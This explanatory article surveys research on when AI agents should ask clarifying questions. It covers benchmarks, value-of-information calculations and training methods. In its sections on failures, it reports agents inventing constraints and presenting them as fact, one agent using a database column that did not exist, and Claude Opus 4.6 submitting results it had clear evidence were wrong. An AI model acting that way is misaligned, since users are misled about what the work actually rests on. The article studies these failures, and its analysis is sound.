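An agent that searches the web can also avoid asking by continuing to search. Tao, Deng and colleagues studied this in *When Search Agents Should Ask* (June 2026) using DiscoBench, a set of 211 multi-step questions, mostly in Chinese, that contain 463 planted ambiguities. For example, a description might fit several people or works, or a question might depend on a ranking whose standard isn't specified. If the agent asks about the ambiguity, a simulated user gives it a clue that separates the candidates.

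Unlike HiL-Bench, DiscoBench has a neutral setting in which the instructions don't mention that a question could be ambiguous. The best model in this setting, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43 percent of the questions correctly, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 41 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 with 40 percent. Without the ambiguities, Gemini answered 81 percent correctly.

Tao and colleagues then warned the agents about possible ambiguity and encouraged them to ask about it. Across ten models, the combined precision and recall score for spotting ambiguities rose from 45 to 65 percent, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 29 to 34 percent. Asking a question can fix one step of a long search, but the agent still has to get every other step right. Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions after the warning and got slightly fewer answers right.

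Asking accurate questions is a separate skill from asking often enough. Qwen3.6-Max's main problem was that it rarely asked. In the neutral setting it asked only about one question per 14 tasks, although about 95 percent of its questions were accurate.

Tao and colleagues also found that agents that searched and then asked got 93 percent of the ambiguous steps right, compared with 57 percent for those that guessed early and 52 percent for those that searched repeatedly before guessing. They conclude that repeated searching is often a sign that the agent has seen several candidates but doesn't ask about them. Agents may also search longest at the hardest steps, which would lower their success rate in any case. Difficulty is less likely to explain the roughly 40-point advantage of asking, although real users wouldn't always have such a decisive clue ready.

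Deep research agents face a related problem, but their long reports have no single correct answer against which a user could check them. In October 2026, Wen and colleagues removed the scope, technical terms and preferences from complete research questions and classified how three agents responded. None of the agents received a hint that the question might be incomplete. These are the results for the most heavily stripped questions in ResearchQA, one of the three question sets:

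| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |

Stated assumptions were more common on another question set, DeepResearch Bench. DR Tulu stated assumptions in 51 percent of its answers to the questions with the most detail removed, but it asked for clarification only 1 percent of the time. When Wen and colleagues removed only the scope from the questions, the three agents hardly ever asked for clarification on any question set.

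On ResearchQA, answers to the stripped questions scored 60 to 65 percent lower on covering what the original questions required, but the citations of DR Tulu and GPT-5.4 supported their claims about as often as before. One original question asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking the sources would not reveal this kind of error, because they can support a report's claims even when it answers the wrong question.

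Some silent guesses did no harm. When Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema, DR Tulu covered the severe cases anyway and kept a perfect score. The grading is strict and penalises an answer that fits the shortened question but not the hidden original. Two of the agents are fairly small models trained for deep research, and the tests left out commercial products whose search steps cannot be inspected, which may ask more often.

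### Paid software commissions

The most demanding recent test covers the agent's work from its first questions to the finished product. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelance platform Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. They used GPT-6 Astra to infer each client's wishes from the original messages. The agent sees an incomplete request and some project files, and can question a simulated client without limit before it starts programming. Another model checks the client's replies for accuracy before the agent sees them.

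After the agent finishes asking questions, the evaluation continues in two separate runs from the same conversation. In one, the agent builds the software, which must pass every test. In the other, it answers about five questions on what the client wants, with half credit for a partly correct answer. Keeping the runs separate prevents these questions from alerting the agent to a requirement it missed.

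In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores, completing 67 percent of the tasks and scoring 87.5 percent on the questions about requirements. Claude Opus 5 completed 63 percent and scored 84 percent on the questions. The weakest of the nine models, GLM-5.3 Flash, completed 39 percent of the tasks.

Li and colleagues tested how much the conversation helps by running two of the cheaper models with no client, with the usual conversation, and with the complete requirements from the start.

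| Tasks completed | No client | After asking questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62 percent of the difference between the two extremes for Luna and 52 percent for Flash. Even with complete requirements, Luna failed 25 percent of the tasks and Flash 29 percent, so some failures come from programming rather than missing information. The comparison doesn't include Astra, so it doesn't show how many of Astra's 33 failures came from each cause.

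The agents mostly stopped asking too soon. By the end of the conversation, the client had fully revealed only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. The agents could work out some of the rest from the project files, which is one reason they scored higher than this on the requirement questions. They also incorrectly described 3 to 6 percent of the requirements that the client had fully explained.

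Li and colleagues let agents ask questions only at the start because real clients may be unavailable later, and because requirements missing from the first request tended to emerge early in the original conversations. In conversations with such requirements, an average of 69.2 percent of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the time between the first and last messages. This supports asking early, but on average nearly a third came later. The timestamps don't show when the freelancer began programming, or whether the client had forgotten to mention a late requirement or had only just decided on it. The simulated client never changes its mind, so the test covers only forgotten requirements.

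The two cheaper models did worse when they were free to alternate between asking and programming. Luna's completion rate fell from 49 to 26 percent and Flash's from 39 to 13 percent. Li and colleagues suspect that the models confused old assumptions with new answers while revising their code. The comparison did not include stronger models, so this weakness could be specific to these two.

SWE-Clar instructs agents to identify decisions that affect the work, ask about missing agreements, and check what the client expects as input and output, so it doesn't test whether they would ask unprompted. Astra may have had an advantage because it helped write the tasks, questions and acceptance tests, and its reading of the original conversations shaped what counts as a requirement. Two human reviewers did check the tasks for consistency.

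### What agents do instead of asking a useful question

The scores count the gaps that agents missed but do not show how they missed them. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) studied how agents miss gaps, using 750 short programming problems, each in three incomplete versions. One version omits the goal, one omits a condition, and one replaces a precise term with a vague one. The study tested 11 coding models and agents, told them to ask instead of guessing, and identified three types of failure.

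The most common failure in first replies was making an assumption without stating it. Given the request "Organize the list of items based on the 'id'", CodeLlama-70B sorted the list in ascending order without mentioning that this was a choice. GPT-5 Coder asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which order. Unstated assumptions can also leave out part of the task. In a HiL-Bench run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but searched for badges of any kind.

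Some agents ask a generic question, such as "Can you provide more details?", which suggests that they suspect something is missing but don't know what. A manager who takes fiscal quarters for granted would probably not think to mention them in reply. In Ambig-SWE, Llama 3.1 asked "Are there any existing workarounds?" and learned little. DeepSeek-V2 asked questions that were too specific, about details of the code that the person reporting a problem would be unlikely to know. Simulated users may make generic questions look worse than they are, because they respond only to specific ones. In ClarEval, the simulated user answers any question that matches nothing in its script by advising the agent to follow standard practice, while a real person might say something useful.

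An agent can also invent a constraint. Li, Wu and Chang give the example "I will assume the data is sorted", which removes the open question by adding a condition the user never set. This resembles a stated assumption, and a careful user can still object to it. The user has less chance to object when the agent treats its invention as a fact. In one HiL-Bench task, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to stand for "stable economic conditions", even though, according to the documentation, the column did not exist in the live database.

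Vague words caused the most failures. Li, Wu and Chang had GPT-4o, by then an old model, write programs with and without the missing information. It solved 89 percent of the problems when it had all the information. When it asked no questions, it solved 10 percent if a condition was missing and 7 percent if a vague word had replaced a precise one. A vague word such as "organize" looks like an ordinary instruction, so nothing about it shows that information is missing.

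Some agents in HiL-Bench also noticed a problem and went ahead. Elfeki and colleagues examined 20 database failures in which Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or made something up, even though it could have asked for help. In eight of them, the agent had clear evidence that its result was wrong and submitted it anyway. The sample is small and another model labelled it, but the pattern resembles that of the search agents that found several candidates and then guessed. Better detection would do little for these agents, because they had already noticed that something was wrong and needed a better way to decide what to do about it.

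## Deciding whether and when to ask

An agent that has noticed a gap in a request still has to decide whether a question is worth the user's time. Under decision theory, it should ask when the value of information exceeds the burden of asking. The value of information is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer minus the expected value of the best action now.

### A worked example

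Suppose an agent is about to build the manager's report with calendar quarters, and there is a 30 percent chance that the manager wants fiscal ones. Redoing the report would take 60 minutes of the manager's time, and answering a question would take 3. If the agent guesses, the manager loses an average of 0.30 × 60 = 18 minutes to rework. A reliable answer prevents that rework, so asking saves 18 − 3 = 15 minutes on average. The whole benefit comes from cases in which the guess was wrong, because when the manager confirms the guess, the agent builds the report it would have built anyway.

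Asking and guessing take the same time on average when the chance of error multiplied by the rework time equals the time the question takes. For a 3-minute question and 60 minutes of rework, that happens at a 3/60, or 5 percent, chance of error. If rework takes only 10 minutes, the break-even point rises to 3/10, or 30 percent, and the agent in the example could just as well guess.

An agent with a fixed confidence threshold can't make this distinction. If a developer tells it to ask whenever it is less than 90 percent sure, it will ask when there is a 15 percent chance of 10 minutes' rework, an average loss of 1.5 minutes, but not when there is an 8 percent chance of 60 minutes' rework, an average loss of 4.8 minutes. Mistakes can also do harm beyond rework. If the wrong report would reach the board and harm the manager as much as losing ten hours, a question is worth asking at any chance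 of error above 0.5 percent.

Most questions have several possible answers, so the general formula averages over them:

VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y* | *q*) · V(*y*) − V₀

Here P is the probability of getting answer *y* to question *q*, V(*y*) is the expected value of the best action after that answer, and V₀ is the expected value of the best action now. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) says this value is positive only if an answer can change the agent's beliefs, its authorization, or the value of its later actions. Authorization is included because an agent can be nearly certain that the manager wants the report emailed to the board and still need permission to send it.

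### Users who don't know, or answer wrongly

The example assumes that the manager knows which quarters the report needs. If the manager knows this only with probability *r*, and the question takes 3 minutes either way, asking saves an average of 18*r* minutes before subtracting those 3 minutes. It saves time overall only if *r* is above 3/18, or about 17 percent. That threshold is low, but *r* may be even lower for a manager who has never thought about quarters, in which case the agent does better to guess openly or show a preview.

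A wrong answer from the user does more damage than no answer, because the agent will act on it. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of agents that remember a user's preferences, derives a condition for agents that will follow whatever the user replies. Such an agent should ask only when its own chance of error exceeds the user's chance of error plus the ratio of the loss from asking to the loss from a mistake. If the manager in the example gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, the break-even point rises from 5 to 15 percent. An agent with a 30 percent chance of error should still ask, but it saves 9 minutes instead of 15.

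### Estimating the value in practice

The example supplies the 30 percent, but a real agent has to estimate it. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model do this. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want. For each candidate question, it predicts how likely each answer is and revises its probabilities as if it had received that answer. A program then calculates how much better the best action would become and subtracts a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest positive result, or acts if no result is positive.

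They tested the method on flight recommendations, online shopping and a guessing game. In the game, the agent had to identify either an animal from a list of 100, for 1 point, or a patient's disease from a list of 15, for 10 points. The rival methods asked a fixed number of questions or asked until the model reached a set level of confidence. Dong and colleagues tried nine settings of these methods at each cost and kept the best one, which gave the rivals an advantage that a developer wouldn't have in practice. These are the results of the guessing game with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

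| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0.00 |

With the penalty for asking set at 0.20, the best competing agent was one that never asked. With accurate probabilities, the rule could not do worse than this on average, because it asks only when it expects a net gain. The negative score therefore suggests that the model overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. Overconfidence instead makes an agent ask too little. If an agent puts the chance that the manager means fiscal quarters at 4 percent when it is really 30, it will not ask, and the manager loses the 15 minutes that a question would have saved.

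The experiments used candidate questions prepared in advance, so they test whether a model can evaluate questions, not whether it can generate them. The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that has no use by itself but would lead to a valuable second one.

### Uncertainty that doesn't matter

Putting a value on every outcome is hard, so many methods measure how much uncertainty a question would remove. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy of the possible solutions before the answer, minus the average entropy after it:

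EIG(*q*) = H(solutions) − Σ P(*a* | *q*) · H(solutions given *a*)

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) used sampling to estimate how much information a question would provide. In an animal-guessing game, the model listed 20 animals that fit the answers so far and proposed five yes-or-no questions. It then answered each question for each animal, and the program picked the question that divided the animals most evenly. A question that splits 20 candidates into 10 and 10 provides 1 bit of information, while one that splits them into 18 and 2 provides 0.47 bits.

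Questions with more possible answers can provide more information. At the extreme, the agent could list all 20 candidates and ask which one the user wants, but the user would have to study all of them. Kobalczyk and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question in their formula but keep it constant in the experiments, so it does not change how the questions rank or how much effort the user must make. They also assume that the user always answers truthfully and never says "I don't know".

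The method found the animal sooner than prompting the model for a good question did. It also produced more correct programs in a coding test where the questions were proposed test cases. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models, all from before 2025, and the advantage was smaller for the more capable ones. In the animal game, treating all candidates as equally likely worked better than weighting them by the model's probabilities. The model gave some animals too much probability, just as an agent can favour calendar quarters.

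A question can have high information gain and still not be worth asking. Suppose the agent drafts 20 versions of the manager's report. Ten have a blue header and ten a grey one, while 18 use calendar quarters and two use fiscal quarters. Assume each option's share of the drafts matches the probability that the manager wants it.

| Question | Information gain | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected loss without asking | Net value of a 3-minute question |
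|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or grey header? | 1 bit | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes | −2.5 minutes |
| Calendar or fiscal quarters? | 0.47 bits | 60 minutes | 6 minutes | +3 minutes |

An agent that maximised information gain would ask about the header. Models trained with information gain as a reward have the same problem.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared the two measures directly. They built an assistant called REVOIR, which estimates the value of information, and an otherwise identical version that uses information gain. Both answered ambiguous questions for a simulated user and treated longer messages as a drawback. With GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain version and another entropy-based method gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Removing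 irrelevant uncertainty therefore mainly wasted the user's time.

In a second test, an assistant cooked meals for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about as many preferences as an assistant that asked at every opportunity, with one-eleventh as many questions. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent, about 6 percentage points more than the assistant that always asked, though some of that lead must come from the examples.

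CONTRA, the coding method from Fang and colleagues, runs code and keeps only the questions whose answers change how the program behaves, instead of estimating a value. But a difference on a single input is enough to keep a question, whether that difference is a crash or the spelling of an error message. The header question would pass this kind of check because the two reports look different.

This may help explain why better questions improved the finished programs only slightly. With GPT-5.5, the agent asked 15 percent of the listed questions when it was simply told to ask or write code, and 37 percent with CONTRA. The share of underspecified tasks that it solved at the first attempt rose only from 62.5 to 64.6 percent, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro from 56.1 to 57.3 percent. Many of the additional questions probably concerned choices that the agent would have guessed correctly or that the tests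 didn't check. In other cases, the agent may have received the right answer and still written a faulty program.

When Fang and colleagues removed the step that discards questions the request already answers, precision with GPT-5-mini fell from 36 to 26 percent, a slightly larger drop than when they removed the comparison of programs. Rereading the request takes far less computation than writing and running six programs for each question. A faster version of CONTRA checks a question only when the agent is about to ask it, which cuts the number of questions checked by 66 to 96 percent. It performed about as well as the original with three of the four models, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro the combined precision and recall score fell from 50 to 36 percent.

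### Acting first and accepting a correction

Sometimes the quickest way to learn what the user wants is to do the work and see whether they object. Suppose the manager will look at the table as soon as it is ready, and changing the quarters then takes 5 minutes. If the agent guesses, corrections take 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 minutes on average, half the time that asking takes.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for this option by adding the value of a likely correction to the value of acting. They ran their question-answering test in two forms, one where the assistant's answer ended the conversation and one where the user could reject the answer and explain what was wrong. When Llama 3.1 8B ran each method, only REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total once the user could correct it, while the other methods needed more. Extra reasoning alone did not produce this kind of judgment. Without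 an explicit procedure for weighing questions, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few at any reasoning setting above "low", even when its answer was final.

The simulated user in that test was meant to spot and correct wrong answers. A real manager may not notice that a tidy table uses the wrong quarters, and the agent can't take back an email that the board has already received. Acting first therefore makes sense only when the user can see the guess and the agent can undo the action.

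Fang and colleagues built an extension for Claude Code that shows such guesses to the user. When the agent finishes a change, the extension lists the choices that the request left open and plausible alternatives. For example, after a request to add Brotli compression to a Python library, it flagged that the feature needs a newer version of another package than the library requires. On 40 small tasks, the extension listed 262 decisions, 116 of which came only from its independent review of the code, not from the agent's own report. Fang and colleagues did not test whether developers read these lists or act on them.

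### How agents behave when asking is costly

*LHAW* provides the main test of whether agents adjust to the burden of asking a question. It contains 285 incomplete versions of longer tasks from three existing tests: MCP-Atlas, which involves many different online tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software repairs.

A model first divided each complete task into pieces of information. It scored how critical each piece was and how easily an agent could guess it, both from 0 to 1, and ranked the pieces by criticality × (1 − guessability). This is a rough estimate of the value of information, since it multiplies the loss from a wrong guess by the chance of making one. The researchers then removed one or two pieces and ran agents on the incomplete tasks. The agents always failed without the missing information in 121 of the 285 tasks,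 and the outcome varied in 94. In the other 70, the agents filled the gap correctly, so a question would have had little or no value.

Models differed in how much they gained from each question. On MCP-Atlas, access to a simulated user raised pass@3 by 32 percentage points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions, so it gained only 0.07 points per question, compared with Sonnet's 0.17. The benefit also depended on what information was missing. When tasks lacked background knowledge, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 92 percent of them without asking, and access to the user did not improve this. When tasks lacked a rule or threshold, access to the user raised its success rate from 37 to 78 percent.

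*LHAW* varied how disruptive a question would be by adding a sentence or two about the user to Sonnet 4.5's instructions on MCP-Atlas. One version described a supervisor sitting with the agent, waiting to answer. Another described someone who was working on other things but available. A third described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Without any user to ask, the agent passed an average of 39.3 percent of a task's checkpoints.

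| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Checkpoint score |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 56.0% |
| No description | 186 | 62.6% |
| Working but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| Supervisor waiting to answer | 266 | 64.9% |

The agent asked fewer questions when it was told that asking was burdensome, and it mostly dropped the less necessary ones. It asked about once per run when the information was essential and the supervisor was waiting, but only 0.22 times per run when it could fill the gap itself and the user was a busy executive.

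Additional questions had diminishing returns. The version with no description asked 62 more questions than the executive version and scored 6.6 points higher. Over 300 runs, that is 20 more completed tasks, or one for every three questions. Going from no description to the waiting supervisor added another 80 questions and 2.3 points, or one more completed task for every 12 questions. If each question takes 3 minutes of the user's time, the questions add up to about 35 minutes for each of those last tasks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a failed task would be, and the value-of-information rule leads to the same comparison.

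This experiment tested only one model on one set of tasks, and a difference as small as half a point could be due to chance. The instructions also told the agent how to account for the burden of interruptions, such as by making reasonable assumptions about minor details for the executive. The results therefore show that Sonnet 4.5 can follow a policy on interruptions, but not that it would work out a sensible one by itself.

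### How the value of an answer falls during the work

The cost of a wrong guess depends on how much the agent has already built on it. Gulati and colleagues express this as a bound:

VOI(*t*) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − C(*t*))

VOI(0) is the value of an answer at the start, and C(*t*) is the share of the work that the agent has committed to a guess by time *t*. In the manager's example, the answer is worth 18 minutes at the start. It is worth at most 9 minutes once half of the work that depends on the quarters is done, and at most 3 minutes once C reaches 83 percent. At that point, asking a question that takes 3 minutes no longer saves time.

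The bound assumes that the agent can't recover work it has committed, which is true of a sent email but not of a table it can rebuild in seconds. Gulati and colleagues expected C to rise quickly when the goal is missing, because nearly every later step depends on it, and more slowly when the agent lacks an input it may discover along the way, such as the name of a data source. They did not measure C, so their experiment tests these expectations and not the bound.

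The researchers took 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW* and gave agents the missing information at a chosen moment, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent as many actions as the same model needed with complete instructions. For comparison, agents also attempted each task with complete instructions and with no clarification. With three attempts per condition and up to four models, the experiment had more than 6,000 runs. Agents could not ask questions, so the experiment measured the value of an answer separately from an agent's skill at asking for it.

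These are the pass@3 scores for the most informative groups of tasks:

| Missing information | None given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
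| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10 percent of the way through a task was almost as good as having it from the start, and by 70 percent it no longer helped. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10 percent is after the first action or two. In one task, the agents had to export data for a spreadsheet without knowing the format, and all of them chose JSON. An agent that learned early that the user wanted CSV produced it. When they learned this halfway through, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions, and at 90 percent all three had already finished the file in the wrong format.

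Gulati and colleagues conclude that missing inputs are worth supplying until about halfway through a task. The evidence for this on MCP-Atlas is thin. Agents given the inputs 30 or 50 percent of the way through scored 0.36, only 0.03 higher than without clarification. That difference is about one of the 28 combinations of task and model in that group. None of the improvements for inputs was statistically significant. For goals and constraints, the latest significant improvement came at 30 percent, and only in tasks that agents always failed without the information. The software tasks suggest that inputs stay useful for longer, since agents given them at 90 percent still scored 0.75, compared with 0.63 without them.

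Timing made no clear difference on TheAgentCompany. Agents solved at most 29 percent of these tasks even with complete instructions, so an answer could do little to improve their results.

### Is a late answer worse than none?

The timing study's results contradict its abstract, which states that clarification of any kind after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. On the software tasks, agents that learned a missing constraint 90 percent of the way through scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for agents that never learned it. Across the 11 groups in the three sets of tasks, clarification at 90 percent led to a higher score than no clarification in six groups, the same score in three and a lower score in two. The only sizeable drop was for inputs on MCP-Atlas, from 0.33 to 0.25, a difference of about two of 28 combinations.

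The software tasks are an imperfect counterexample because their length varies from 1 to 121 actions. When an agent with full instructions needs only one action, all five messages arrive after that action, so some of the "late" answers were early. The safest conclusion is that late answers usually help less than early ones, but there is no good evidence that they generally do harm.

In theory, a correct answer that takes no time or effort to get can't make an ideal agent worse off, because the agent could ignore it. Real agents can still damage their work by revising it badly. Gulati and colleagues describe agents that learned halfway through a budget report that all figures should be in thousands, and introduced rounding errors while converting them. In SWE-Clar, the test based on freelance software jobs, two cheaper models likewise did worse when they could mix questions with programming.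 These failures of revision would also affect a user who changed their mind.

### Is asking in half of the sessions too much?

Gulati and colleagues also let agents choose when to ask, in 300 sessions on incomplete office tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 and Gemini 3 Flash in none. They therefore call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier".

But every one of these tasks lacked information, and the instructions told the agents that critical details might be missing and to use the question tool to get them. Asking in 52 percent of the sessions therefore looks more like asking too little than too much. Not asking may have been justified in some sessions, because agents can fill the gap themselves in about a sixth of the office tasks from which the researchers drew the sessions. Even so, asking in most sessions would have been reasonable.

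Whether an agent over-asks depends on its individual questions, not on the share of sessions in which it asks one. By that standard, GPT-5.2 may well over-ask. It asked the user 89 questions in its 52 sessions, while Sonnet never asked more than one. In *LHAW*, a model judge found unnecessary questions in 38 percent of the GPT-5.2 runs that included questions, the highest share of the five models.

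The study also concludes that no model asked at the right time. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 percent of the way through a session and Sonnet 50 percent, well past the best moment to ask about a missing goal. But the estimate of that moment comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, while the sessions used office tasks, where the timing of goal information made no measurable difference. Sonnet succeeded in 11 percent of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3 percent, although Sonnet asked less often and later. These figures don't show how much of the difference is due to the questions and how much to the models' other abilities.

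### Looking first and asking before committing

The timing results favour early questions, but an agent that asks all its questions at the start can't ask about gaps it finds later. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found far more of the gaps after exploring the database than from the task description alone.

The two findings are consistent if the agent measures its progress by what it has committed, as C does, rather than by the number of steps. Reading a file or listing a user's orders commits nothing, so the value of an answer hardly falls until the agent starts to build on a guess. In the shirt example, the agent should ask after opening the order history and before returning anything.

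How long an agent can safely explore varies with the task. Gulati and colleagues looked at the actions taken before each message and counted as wasted those that an agent with complete instructions would not have taken. In the office tasks, none of the actions in the first 10 percent were wasted, because opening a browser or finding a folder is useful under any reading of the request. By 90 percent, the wasted share was 22 percent. On MCP-Atlas, it was already 38 percent at the 10 percent mark. The measure overstates waste because it also counts searches that helped the agent understand the task.

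An agent can also keep working while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that knows what is missing and can search the records for it, ask the user, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the answer is in the records, and that a search finds it half the time when it is there. The first search has a 30 percent chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21 percent chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14 percent chance.

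The more disruptive an interruption is, the more searches the agent should make before asking. In one example, the penalty is 0.1 for each search, 1 for each period of delay and 1 for the user's effort in answering, and the user is available half the time. The agent should ask at once if the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. If the user is busy when the agent asks, the agent can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

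Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can be a reason for an agent to ask its question sooner. An agent with nothing else to do wastes time while it waits for an answer, so it should first try a promising search. An agent with other work can do that work while it waits, whereas searching would take time away from it. In one example, the penalty for interrupting the user is 1, and the agent has a single search that is certain to find the answer if the records contain it. Having other work then changes the best first step from searching to asking whenever the chance that the records contain the answer is between 42 and 52.5 percent. At 50 percent, the extra work raises the chance that the user ends up answering from 50 to 75 percent. An agent that still has to convert the report's currencies should therefore ask the manager about the quarters now and do the conversion in the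 meantime.

The best choice also depends on what else the user has to answer. Suppose three agents work for the same manager. Agent A has an urgent task, but its answer is probably in the records. Agent B's answer is probably not there, and agent C's certainly isn't. If only A and B need help, the manager should answer A first because its task is urgent. If C also needs help, the manager should answer B first, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the manager free to help C. Agents can't produce both orders if each one scores its request using only its own task.

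Wang and colleagues therefore designed a method that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 percent of the lowest possible and 18 to 31 percent lower than with three common rules for when to ask. For these simulations, they assumed that the user's answers are always correct and that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed, how often the user is available and the cost of an interruption.

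## Training models to ask useful questions

Value-of-information methods add a calculation to a trained model without changing the model itself. Developers can also train a model to ask useful questions. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Whether the model learns to ask questions depends on what the score measures.

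### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Chat models learn partly from people's preferences. A rater reads a conversation, compares several next replies and picks the best. Suppose one reply to the manager is a finished table in calendar quarters and another is "Do you mean fiscal or calendar quarters?" The table looks more helpful because the rater never sees the better table the manager would have received after answering. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so often assume one meaning and answer.

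*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two scoring methods fail to reward a reply that asks questions. A user wanted a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately supplied code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user had not requested. The other asked about the user's preferences and setup. A model that rated only helpfulness gave the incorrect code the higher score. A score based only on correct code was zero for both replies, since the second contained no code yet.

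Tests of finished work have a similar flaw. Trinh and colleagues point out that popular programming and database tests score only the result, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores as well as one that checks. Suppose 70 percent of managers want calendar quarters and nobody is available to answer questions. An agent that always guesses calendar quarters scores 70 percent, while one that stops to ask scores zero. Training on such tasks would teach the agent to guess.

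### Scoring a reply by what happens next

Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to let raters answer the clarifying question and see the model's next reply before they judge the question. Their experiments used simulated users. The requests were Google searches for which several people had marked answers, and each distinct answer stood for a user who wanted it. A clarifying question's score was the share of these users who ended up with the answer they wanted. Direct answers were scored the same way, and ties went to the direct answer.

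Suppose ten managers send the same request and seven want calendar quarters. Building the table in calendar quarters without asking scores 0.7. Asking which quarters they want scores 1, provided the model then builds the right table each time. Asking about the colour of the header still leaves three managers with the wrong table, so it also scores 0.7, and the direct answer wins the tie. This rule discourages useless questions but doesn't count the effort of answering, so a question that helps one manager in a hundred would still beat a direct answer.

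Zhang and colleagues trained three small models to ask a question in response to every request. The models' combined precision and recall for the users' answers was 4 to 6 points higher than with a scoring model trained on single replies. Learning when to ask was harder. When the Llama 2 version could choose whether to ask, its choices matched human labels of which requests were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for random choices.

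An earlier method, *STaR-GATE* (2024), also used simulated users. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues had a model question users with different personas, then trained it to imitate the conversations that had good outcomes. Because they selected whole conversations, a useless question in a successful conversation gets as much credit as the question that made it succeed.

CollabLLM looks further ahead and scores each reply separately. For a reply *m*, a conversation so far *h* and a user's goal *g*, the reward is

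MR(*m* | *h*, *g*) = E[R(*h*, *m*, later turns | *g*)]

E is the average over possible continuations, which the system estimates by having GPT-4o-mini play the user for a few more turns. R is task success plus a 0-to-1 rating of how interactive the conversation was, minus a penalty for the amount of text. In the Python example, the questions scored much higher than the code when the system looked two or three turns ahead, because by then the user had answered and the model had written a correct function.

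With simulated users, training raised the share of coding problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved from 9.3 to 13.0 percent, while an instruction to ask questions raised it only to 11.0 percent. The interactivity rating could reward lively but useless questions. The text penalty discourages them, but it is capped at 1, so text beyond that point adds no further penalty.

### Rewarding the reply and the decision to ask

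*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) introduces CIGAsk, a training method that gives separate credit for asking a useful question and for deciding correctly whether to ask. It adds two terms to the usual 0-to-1 score for the final answer.

One term measures how much the user's reply helps:

IG = ln P(right answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P(right answer | conversation without the reply)

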